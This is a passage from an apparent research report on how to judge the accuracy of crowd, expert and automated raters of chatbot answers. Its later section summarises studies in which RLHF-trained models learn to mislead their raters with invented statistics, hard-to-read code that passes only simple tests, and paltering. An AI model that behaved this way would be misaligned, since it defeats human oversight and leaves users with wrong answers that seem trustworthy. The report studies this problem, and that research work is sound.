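All these methods assume that, given the right answer, raters' errors are independent. If raters make the same mistakes, their agreement on those mistakes raises the accuracy estimates. Raters who are right 60% of the time but agree 90% of the time would get an accuracy estimate of about 95%, since ½ + ½√(2 × 0.9 − 1) ≈ 0.947.

This could happen if each AI answer gave every rater the same first impression. If that impression is right on 61% of questions and each rater independently goes along with it 95% of the time, the raters will be about 60% accurate and agree 90% of the time. The 95% estimate is then a good measure of how reliably they report the impression. A majority of 101 such raters would be right about 61% of the time, although treating the 95% as their accuracy would imply that the majority is nearly certain to be right.

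With extra raters, there are more agreement rates than unknowns, so a company can check whether the rates are consistent with independent errors. In this example the company would find nothing wrong, because the raters are independent given the shared impression, and their votes look exactly like those of independent raters with 95% accuracy. The check would work better if only some of the raters shared a misconception, because they would then agree with one another more than with the rest.

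### Three or more options

When questions have more than two options, accuracy can be measured without assuming that raters beat chance. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves this for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. If errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, and at least three models are not exactly at chance level, the pattern of answers determines every model's accuracy.

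With two options, a rater who avoids the right answer always chooses the only wrong one, so their votes look like an accurate rater's with the options swapped. With four options, a rater who is right 10% of the time chooses each of the three wrong options 30% of the time, while a rater who is right 70% of the time chooses each wrong option only 10% of the time. An observer can tell these two patterns apart without knowing which option is right.

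Agreement between pairs can still be ambiguous. On four options, two raters who are each right 40% of the time agree on 28% of questions, and so do two who are each right 10% of the time. A third rater of the same accuracy separates the cases, because all three agree on 8.8% of questions if they are 40% accurate and on 8.2% if they are 10% accurate. In general, for K options, a rater's accuracy is

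1/K + (K − 1)/(K − 2) × T/S,

where S measures how far two other raters agree beyond chance and T is the corresponding measure for all three. With two options, K − 2 is zero and the formula no longer works. Even with four, the difference between 8.8% and 8.2% is so small that a single trio would need to judge more than 8,000 of the same questions to show it reliably.

The method now depends on the assumption that errors are evenly spread, rather than on the assumption that raters do better than chance. If raters choose the right option 10% of the time, one popular wrong option 70% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, their votes follow the same pattern as those of raters who are right 70% of the time, so the method would report 70% accuracy. This mistake is most likely when a wrong option matches a common misconception.

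Rozza and colleagues tested nine small language models on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. They used a simplified Dawid–Skene procedure to estimate the models' accuracies without reference labels, then used these estimates to weight the models' votes.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | 63.0% |
| Equal weights, eight answers per model | 71.4% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |
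| Weights from reference labels, eight answers per model | 76.2% |
| Weights from agreement alone, eight answers per model | 76.9% |

Agreement was thus about as useful as reference labels for deciding how much weight to give each model, even though the assumptions were false. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% to 44% of the time, more than ten percentage points above what independent errors would produce.

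Agreement was much less useful for estimating the accuracy of the models or the final verdicts. Rozza and colleagues also tried two earlier methods that estimate accuracy from agreement. Both ranked the nine models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overestimated every model's accuracy, by averages of 14 and 10 percentage points. The weighted vote had an average confidence of 99.1% in its verdicts, but only 76.9% of them were right. A company could reasonably use such methods to decide which raters to keep, but a 10-point overestimate can make a rater who is right less than half the time appear to be right more than half the time.

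The starting point mattered here too. When each model gave a single answer, the accuracy estimates that best fitted the answers rated the strongest models as unreliable, and the resulting verdicts were right about 9% of the time. The procedure avoided this false solution when it started by assuming every model was right 60% of the time, but always reached it when it started from 30%.

### Questions with known answers

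Many companies test raters by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. On those questions, they can measure accuracy without inferring the right answers from the raters' own responses. This can reveal errors that go unnoticed because the raters all make them. For example, the raters above, whose accuracy was estimated at 95%, would get only about 60 out of 100 known-answer questions right.

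If agreement between raters implies that one of them is right either 80% or 20% of the time, ten questions with known answers will usually show which. An 80% rater gets at least six right 97% of the time, while a 20% rater does so less than 1% of the time. Measuring accuracy directly takes more questions. A rater who gets 60 out of 100 right has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, which only just rules out guessing. Ruling it out with the same certainty takes about 380 questions for a rater with 55% accuracy and about 9,600 for one with 51%.

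Pooling many raters reduces the number of questions each must answer, but the company still needs a wide range of questions. If 1,000 people judge the same 20 answers, the company learns precisely how well they do on those 20, which may not be typical. For example, if 30% of all questions are misleading, a random set of 20 has about an 11% chance of containing three or fewer, which would make the crowd look much better than it is.

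A larger problem is that a company can only test raters on questions that someone has been able to answer. Raters may also find these questions easier, since whatever gave the company the answer, such as a textbook or a calculation, may help them too. Someone who judges the dates of treaties correctly 85% of the time might do no better than chance at judging whether an AI has explained a rare symptom correctly. The company therefore has to assume that raters' accuracy on the test carries over to the questions it can't check.

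Companies can make that assumption more plausible by using questions that specialists have settled recently and whose answers raters can't look up, or by inserting an error into a correct answer. Inserted errors don't need to be labelled separately, but they may be easier to notice than the ones a chatbot makes by itself. Raters must also be unable to recognise the test questions, or they may take more care over them.

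### Expert labels

When nobody can prove an answer right, a company can ask an expert and treat the expert's verdict as the reference label. A rater's measured accuracy then depends on the expert's mistakes as well as the rater's own. If an expert is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a rater on 80%, they could agree on anywhere from 70% to 90% of them.

| How their errors overlap | Rater's measured accuracy | Rater's true accuracy |
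|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same question | 70% | 80% |
| Their errors are independent | 74% | 80% |
| The rater makes all of the expert's mistakes and others | 90% | 80% |

Scoring raters against an imperfect expert can make them look better or worse than they are. Raters who learned the subject from the same textbook as the expert will get credit for repeating the textbook's errors, while raters who know the correct answers will lose points.

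The company must also know that the expert is reliable, which is Goldman's problem again. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those experts consider fundamental. A credential such as a medical degree is good evidence of reliability when outsiders can check the profession's record of success, and weaker evidence when practitioners have only had one another's approval.

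### Outcomes that arrive later

Goldman avoids this circularity by pointing out that some claims a novice can't judge today are easy to check later. For example, most people alive now could only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day could find out by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't, and a novice can recognise this without learning astronomy.

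A person who can't diagnose a faulty air conditioner can still see whether it works after a repair. Raters of AI answers could build similar track records by judging forecasts, code that either runs or crashes, and advice that somebody follows. But outcomes can mislead, because a patient may recover in spite of the treatment. Goldman therefore asks whether a treated patient or machine recovers faster than untreated ones.

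Luck can also make a rater look accurate. If 1,000 raters guess on ten yes-or-no forecasts, about one will get all ten right, and a company looking for its best rater will pick that person. Goldman points out that many expert tasks, such as choosing which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient, have so many possible answers that repeated success by guessing is very unlikely. Guessing works more often when raters can only approve or reject, so a company that uses this format needs longer records to tell skill from luck.

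Goldman also argues that a few experts with proven records can give us reason to trust others, because they can train people and assess their competence. Their assessments provide evidence even where claims cannot be checked directly. This works only if skill at questions with visible outcomes carries over to questions without them, and if the proven experts can recognise skill in others.

### Paying raters to predict one another

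Peer prediction rewards people according to how well their answers help to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. A separate, possibly much weaker model estimates how probable one participant's answer is, then does so again after seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer served as the clue receives the score

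log P(other's answer, given this answer) − log P(other's answer).

In their illustration, three participants explain when a rule of evidence law does not apply, and one of them invents an exception involving a mind-reading specialist. Adding this answer to the predictor's input lowers the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so the inventor scores −16.4 for that pair. The inventor's scores over all pairs add up to −16.7, while the other two participants total 34.9 and 33.8.

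Qiu and colleagues prove that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how likely different combinations of answers are, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives higher rewards. People don't all start with the same beliefs, so a second theorem relaxes this requirement for large and varied groups whose beliefs differ only within limits.

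In experiments with models that had learned to deceive, automated judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold. This is encouraging for cases where evaluators know less than those they evaluate.

But honesty in these theorems means reporting one's own belief, even if it is false. If most raters believe that astronauts could see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, a rater who honestly reports that belief earns a good score because the report helps to predict what the others will say. Peer prediction could discourage a contractor from choosing at random, but it can't correct a mistake that everyone makes in good faith. It might even reward raters for consulting the same chatbot, since the chatbot's judgment would predict theirs very well.

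### Automated judges checked against the crowd

A company that uses an automated judge to avoid human error still needs evidence that the judge is accurate. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test that needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 examples. For each annotator in turn, the test compares how closely the judge and that annotator match the remaining annotators. The judge passes if it does at least as well as the people it would replace, after allowing for its lower cost. At least one model passed on nine of ten datasets.

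This is a sensible way to decide whether a model can take over a job that people already do, but it doesn't show that either the model or the people are right. Annotators might be correct on 80% of questions and all make the same mistakes on the other 20%. A perfect judge would then agree with them 80% of the time, and a judge that repeated their mistakes would agree 100% of the time, so the test would favour the less accurate judge.

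*Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes a system that needs no reference labels. Crowd workers write short answers to factual questions, and the system scores each worker by a form of voting that favors answers similar to other workers' answers. It then gives higher-scoring workers more influence and repeats the process. Finally, it scores a language model by comparing its answers with the workers'. This worked well in tests even with many poor workers, as one would expect if right answers resemble one another and wrong ones differ. A popular wrong answer would defeat the system just as it defeats the method of Rozza and colleagues.

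If a company validates a judge on crowd verdicts and then uses that judge to measure the crowd's accuracy, the result shows only how consistent the crowd is with itself. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version of their test that replaces the group with a single expert. This version can reveal mistakes the crowd shares, if the expert doesn't make them too.

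## How closely crowds match experts on general questions

Most studies of crowds use expert verdicts as reference labels, so they measure agreement with experts rather than accuracy. Experts also disagree with one another, so an imperfect match between crowd and experts is hard to interpret without knowing how closely the experts agree.

### Checking the news

News fact-checking provides some of the most encouraging evidence. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) studied 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read only the headlines and opening lines of 20. Half of the recruits also saw each article's publisher. Everyone rated the articles on seven scales related to accuracy, and the researchers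 averaged these ratings into one score.

The fact-checkers' scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. When raters knew who the publisher was, the average score from a politically balanced crowd of eight had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher.

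Allen and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could separate true articles from the rest, using the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the reference label. A crowd of 26 rated a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen article that wasn't true 86% of the time. This figure was at least 90% for the articles on which all three fact-checkers gave the same verdict, about half of the total, and at most 78% for the others. We can't tell from agreement figures whether the disputed articles were harder for everyone or the crowd was sometimes right when most of the fact-checkers were wrong.

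The correlations are also less favourable to the crowd than they look. The researchers compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average is easier to predict, because some of the fact-checkers' individual quirks cancel out. If three fact-checkers have a correlation of 0.62 with one another, a crowd that has a correlation of 0.66 with their average has one of about

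0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3) ≈ 0.57

with a single fact-checker, which is below 0.62. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, point out that the appendix to the earlier study contains this like-for-like comparison, and that fifty lay raters did slightly worse on it than one fact-checker. That is still a good result for people who read only a headline and a few lines.

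Resnick and colleagues ran a fairer test on 368 articles, many of them from the same Facebook set. Four journalists researched every article and rated how misleading it was on a seven-point scale. Crowd workers rated the same articles. Some only read the article, some also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and some read links the searchers had submitted. Each article received 54 ratings from each group. The researchers then measured how well a crowd's average predicted each journalist's ratings, compared with the average of one, two or three of the other journalists.

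| | Only read the article | Searched for evidence | Read links others had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one rater with one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Sixteen raters who searched for evidence predicted a journalist's ratings better than three other journalists did. Individual searching may have worked better than shared links because people who read the same links can make the same mistakes. But 28% of the recruits assigned to search got through the qualification stage, versus 41% of those assigned only to read, so the searchers may also have been more diligent.

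A crowd can beat experts on this test without knowing more than they do. Two randomly chosen searchers agreed less than two journalists did, with a correlation of 0.47 between their ratings compared with 0.65. But the averages of two groups of 18 searchers had a correlation of 0.94, because most of the random variation had cancelled out. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the whole group shares. About seven liberal searchers could match three journalists, while 18 conservative searchers could not match two. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the liberal raters were more accurate or the journalists shared their political leanings.

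### A less favourable result

*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found that crowds did worse than professionals at judging news stories. About 90 Americans and a group of fact-checkers judged each of 135 popular stories from low-quality news sites within 72 hours of publication. Their article *A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) reports that crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict on less than 63% of the stories, while a single fact-checker matched the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Using only raters with high political knowledge raised the crowd's figure to just 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's responses reached 68%, close to the 69.4% for a single fact-checker on the same subset of stories.

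Chance could explain part of the gap. Resnick and colleagues calculate that, with only 135 stories, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Timing is another plausible explanation. When their own raters judged 98 stories from the same collection weeks or months after publication, crowds of 19 or more outperformed three journalists. By then, other outlets may have published corrections that a search would find. If timing is the reason, crowds should do better on AI answers about well-documented subjects than on answers about very recent news.

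*References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* cites recent experiments as evidence that even fairly small groups of non-experts can be about as accurate as experts. The experiments described here support only the narrower claim that such groups can sometimes predict an expert's verdict about as well as another expert can.

The favourable results also come from raters who judged the articles they were assigned, whereas social media platforms have adopted systems in which users choose what to check. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its expert fact-checking with Community Notes, a system developed at X in which users write corrections and other users vote on whether they are helpful. According to *Trust the crowd*, when people choose what to check, they more often pick claims by those they disagree with. Raters who are accurate on assigned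 articles may therefore leave many errors on their own side unchecked.

### Opposite verdicts, same ranking

The most direct comparison of crowds and experts on AI answers is by Jha. Two people from each group judged each pair of answers, and on 2,885 pairs the two people in each group agreed with each other. The crowd and the experts chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Their labels differed on 23.6% if we also count pairs that only one group called a tie.

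Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because pairs on which people are unanimous are probably easier than the rest. Across all 10,461 pairs, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how split votes are settled. Splits are common because the two experts disagreed with each other about half the time.

Two groups of specialists can differ just as much. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts picked opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 pairs where each group was unanimous. Some of the disagreement between crowds and experts may therefore come from differences in taste or in how people read the instructions, rather than from a lack of expertise. Nobody established which answers were correct, so these figures don't show how often either group was wrong.

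Crowds and experts still ranked the six models identically, which can happen when reversed verdicts offset each other. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B on 550 of 1,000 questions, and a crowd reverses 92 of the 1,000 verdicts. If 50 of the reversals go against A and 42 go in its favour, A still wins 542 times. Its win rate falls by only 0.8 percentage points, even though more than 9% of the verdicts have changed. If all 92 reversals went against A, it would win only 458 times and B would take the lead. A ranking can be reliable even when individual verdicts aren't, provided that the errors don't consistently favour one model.

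In Jha's data, switching from experts to the crowd moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The difference between neighbouring models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Assuming a normal distribution, a pair 4 points apart has about a 6% chance of swapping, and a pair 2.2 points apart about a 20% chance.

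Adding models within the same range of win rates narrows the gaps between them and creates more neighbouring pairs. Ten evenly spaced models would form nine neighbouring pairs, each about 2.2 points apart. If each pair has a 20% chance of swapping order, the chance that at least one pair swaps is roughly 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. Jha's more exact figure is 86%.

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one model changes place |
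|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

These are rough estimates because they extrapolate from only six models. In Jha's check, repeatedly resampling the real comparisons also changed the six-model ranking in 28% of cases. But this close match is weaker support for the formula than it appears, because the real models weren't evenly spaced. Two of them were only 0.8 points apart, and the same formula gives that pair alone a 38% chance of swapping.

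If changing the voters shifted Arena's win rates as much as it did in Jha's data, some of the closely matched models at the top of Arena's ranking would probably change places. A company can rely on such a ranking to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to pick the best of the top few.

### Search answers and news summaries

Raters agreed only modestly in the largest crowd study of search-based answers in this report, *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025). The study used answers that draw on retrieved web pages and cite them, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers collected 47,320 judgements from 420 crowd workers. Five workers compared each of 1,352 pairs of answers on seven qualities, including coverage, coherence, overall quality and how well they answered the query. The researchers did not ask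 about factual correctness because judging it would have required a close comparison with the sources.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. Alpha averaged only 0.19, but rose to 0.41 after they estimated each worker's competence from the pattern of votes and removed roughly the bottom quarter. This probably filtered out some careless workers. But removing people who often disagree with the others tends to raise agreement even if the people removed were right, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining workers were more accurate.

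In a small check against experts, three of the researchers judged 30 pairs that the crowd had found hard to separate, and they barely agreed with one another either. This suggests that some pairs were too close to call. It gives little evidence of whether the crowd and experts would agree on the other pairs, where a clear majority of the crowd might have been mistaken.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, November 2026) found almost no agreement between crowd workers and experts when it reanalysed ratings of 1,600 news summaries from a 2021 dataset. Five crowd workers and three people with a background in summarisation research had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the summary is faithful to the article), fluency (how well written each sentence is) and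 relevance (whether the summary keeps what matters). The researchers also had two AI models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rate the summaries.

The table gives each source's agreement with the experts' median rating, again measured by Krippendorff's alpha. The last column shows how well one expert agreed with the median of the other two.

| Criterion | Crowd | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | One expert with the others |
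|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

The crowd's ratings did not track the experts' on any criterion. The result for consistency is the most worrying, because consistency is the criterion closest to factual correctness and raters could check it against the article. The experts agreed with one another far more than the crowd agreed with them, so expert disagreement can't explain the result.

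The crowd workers also seem to have given each summary much the same score on every criterion. The average agreement between a crowd's scores on two different criteria was 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the experts, who often rated a summary high on one criterion and low on another. The crowd's "consistency" score therefore probably reflects a general impression of the summary more than its factual accuracy.

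The crowd's alphas could be negative even if it ranked the summaries in roughly the same order as the experts, because alpha also falls when two groups use different parts of the scale. The experts' median fluency rating was 5 for 86% of summaries, while the crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion. The AI models' fluency scores had negative alphas too, but still tended to be higher for summaries that the experts rated higher. The summaries also came from systems that predate today's chatbots and made more obvious errors, so the result may not carry over to current models.

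The dataset also shows that agreement within a crowd is weak evidence of its agreement with experts. In the original 2021 analysis, the crowd workers had an alpha of 0.49 among themselves, higher than the experts' 0.41 in their first round of rating. The experts reached 0.71 only after a second round in which they corrected their ratings.

Gienapp and colleagues used the crowd's verdicts as the reference labels and concluded that GPT-4o judged answers poorly because it seldom agreed with them. Haldar and colleagues used experts' verdicts instead, and the AI models matched those much better than the crowd did on three of the four criteria. The studies used different models and tasks, so both conclusions could be right.

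### What raters reward besides correctness

Crowds and experts can disagree because they give different weight to length, confidence, formatting and citations. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score AI answers overall and another group mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

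In the same study, the researchers told models to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowd workers underestimated the number of factual errors overall, and more so when the answers sounded confident. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't establish that confidence caused the higher scores, but the missed errors show that confidence can affect judgements of fact. Training chatbots on such scores could therefore make them more persuasive without making them more accurate.

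In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) come closer to measuring accuracy, because they knew which answers were wrong. They had GPT-4 write correct and deliberately flawed answers to 40 general questions, and edited them by hand where necessary. One flawed answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", which combines flute-playing and yoga. The crowd was 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The 20 experts held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were well-educated readers rather than specialists in the subjects.

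The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, which can be used to calculate how often one kind of answer should beat another. With ties counted as half a win, the ratings imply the following win rates.

| Comparison | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer beats one of the same length with several major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer beats a longer one with several major errors | 42% | 69% |

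The crowd thus slightly preferred the correct answer when both were the same length, but preferred a longer answer with major errors to a short correct one. The experts favoured the correct answer in both cases. These percentages don't exactly measure rater accuracy, because raters were asked to choose the better answer and might have noticed an error but still preferred the extra detail. But when Wu and Aji had raters judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, the crowd's verdicts did not improve significantly. This suggests many of these raters hadn't noticed the errors or hadn't looked for them.

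Formatting also affects ratings. In the study of search answers by Gienapp and colleagues, bulleted lists received an average overall grade of 4.1 out of 6, compared with 3.4 for essays and 3.1 for answers written like news stories, although the writers had the same source passages for all three styles. Lists may be easier to use, but formatting an answer as a list doesn't make it more likely to be true.

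Voters in a more recent study also tended to favour longer answers and those with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, as Arena's site was then called, on answers from chatbots that search the web. They added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how each was associated with winning. The coefficients were 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. If each describes a difference of one standard deviation, the longer of two otherwise equal answers would win about 58% of the time, and the one with more citations about 55%.

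Voters seem to have rewarded citations whether or not they supported the claim. In a sample of about 800 conversations, an AI system compared each cited page with the claim attached to it. Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficients, 0.285 and 0.273. The simplest explanation is that most people didn't open the links, but the analysis is correlational, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in some other way.

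On 100 of the users' votes, excluding ties, three expert annotators chose the same answer as the user 68% of the time, more than the 50% expected from guessing. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat either the users' or the experts' choices as correct, because only the user knows what they wanted from the question.

People who know the subject appear to read citations more carefully. On *SciArena* (2025), a similar site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, voters preferred answers whose citations supported the claims, and the coefficient for length was only 0.141. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes, accounting for which models had written the answers. It found that voters preferred answers that drew on a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations overall, and that length had no significant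 effect. In a smaller dataset, annotators with doctoral-level training marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

The difference may not be due to expertise alone, since the researchers also judged different questions from those the public asked. Careless votes mostly cancel out in a ranking, but a preference for style doesn't, because a model that writes long answers with many citations benefits in almost every comparison.

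## Specialised questions and persuasive wrong answers

*What's the Difference?* (2026), an article on voice chatbots for self-diagnosis, points out that lay users have few independent grounds for checking medical advice. For example, if a chatbot says that two medicines are safe to take together and names the liver enzyme that breaks down each one, a pharmacist can check the answer, but someone who has never heard of the enzymes can't.

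If such raters guess, their majority is right only half the time. This does limited harm, because a large crowd of guessers splits almost evenly and the company can see that it has learned nothing. Raters do more harm if they rely on a cue that wrong answers also have, such as technical detail. If 70% of raters approve a wrong answer because it names an enzyme, a large crowd will almost always approve it, and the vote will look decisive.

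A few raters who know the subject can make a majority vote reliable even when everyone else guesses. If 10% know the answer and 90% guess, the average rater is right 55% of the time, and a majority vote of about 270 raters is right 95% of the time. But if the other 90% follow a misleading cue and are right only 40% of the time, average accuracy falls to 46%, and a larger crowd does worse. More than one rater in six would then need to know the answer for a large crowd's majority vote to be right.

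Both patterns may be present in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which used 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, chosen because people found them hard. Ninety students were right 47% of the time on average, although their average confidence was 64%. On half the questions, accuracy was between 38% and 58%, roughly what guessing would produce. On the worst question it was 19%, far too low for guessing, and a majority vote of 11 such students would be right about 1% of the time.

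### Training chatbots to win approval

Misleading cues matter more when developers train a chatbot on raters' approval, because the training rewards wrong answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training of this kind, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes mistakes harder to catch. They used two small models, one for reading-comprehension questions and one for programming, and had people judge each model's output before and after the training.

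In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

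The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from human verdicts on similar arguments and once with one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a third reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest test cases for each problem. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who mostly relied on a couple of simple tests.

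| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised the share of all outputs that raters approved by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the first reward, rater accuracy fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, which is below chance. With the second, it fell only to 51.8%, so a company that looked at accuracy alone would conclude that its raters still did slightly better than guessing, and would miss that they approved seven in ten wrong answers.

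Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual raters in the three comparisons, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. Raters also don't seem to have tried less hard after the training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after it, and their time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds. When the researchers rewarded models only for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than the training method in general.

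The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and defended one answer throughout, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

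The programming raters had relevant training and could run the code, yet their error rate rose by 14.4 points, almost as much as the largest rise in the reading task. Some expertise is therefore not enough if a wrong answer can pass the check that experts actually perform.

Raters had three minutes to judge answers about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute to finish one. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the raters' ability and that they tested only two kinds of task. The programming reward also simulated human approval instead of using real human judgments. These limits make it hard to say how large the effect would be for patient raters and current models, but they don't explain why raters made more errors after the model was trained than before, under the same conditions.

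*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related pattern when it compared a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, more than 80% of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In a marketplace test, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. These results support the idea that approval and misleading language can rise together, but they don't measure how often raters accept wrong answers.

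### What an average hides from a majority

A large crowd voting by majority would not necessarily approve every wrong answer, even though the average approval rate was 70.2%. It would if about 70% of people approved each one. But the average would be the same if everyone approved half the wrong answers and about 40% of people approved each of the others. The crowd would then approve the first half and reject the second.

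If raters judge each answer independently, the average approval rate of 70.2% after training means that a majority vote of a very large crowd would approve at least 40% of the wrong answers and possibly all of them. At the pre-training rate of 46.7%, the crowd would approve between none and about 93%. Because these ranges overlap, the averages don't prove that a majority would have done worse after training, but this is likely because approval rose for most individual raters. Confirming it would require many votes on each answer.

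The figures also suggest that each vote carried less information. If half of the reading answers were correct and the false approval rates in the table applied to all the wrong ones, the overall error rates with the Chatbot Arena reward imply the following hit rates.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 65% | 74% |
| False approval rate | 47% | 70% |
| Factor by which one approval multiplies the odds that the answer is correct | 1.4 | 1.05 |
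| Votes needed to tell correct from wrong answers 95% of the time, with the best threshold | about 80 | about 1,700 |

These are rough estimates. Wen and colleagues calculated false approval only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and the last row assumes that all correct answers are equally convincing, and that all wrong ones are too. Still, raising the approval threshold, which can correct for lenient raters, would help little here because raters approved wrong answers almost as often as correct ones. With the other reading reward, the same calculation gives a hit rate of 48% and a false approval rate of 65%, so an approval would be evidence that the answer was wrong.

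### Lay people and medical answers

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, published the votes on each answer separately, which is necessary for applying a majority rule. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers, ten accurate and five inaccurate, about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. Participants said how far they agreed that each answer was accurate, and could choose a neutral option.

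| Chatbot's answer | Called it accurate | Neutral | Called it inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten accurate answers, average | 75.2% | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| Inaccurate, chest pain | 27.0% | 31.3% | 41.7% |
| Inaccurate, rash | 21.7% | 20.0% | 58.3% |
| Inaccurate, headache with disturbed vision | 35.7% | 22.6% | 41.7% |
| Inaccurate, heartburn | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.5% |
| Inaccurate, child with high fever | 17.4% | 11.3% | 71.3% |

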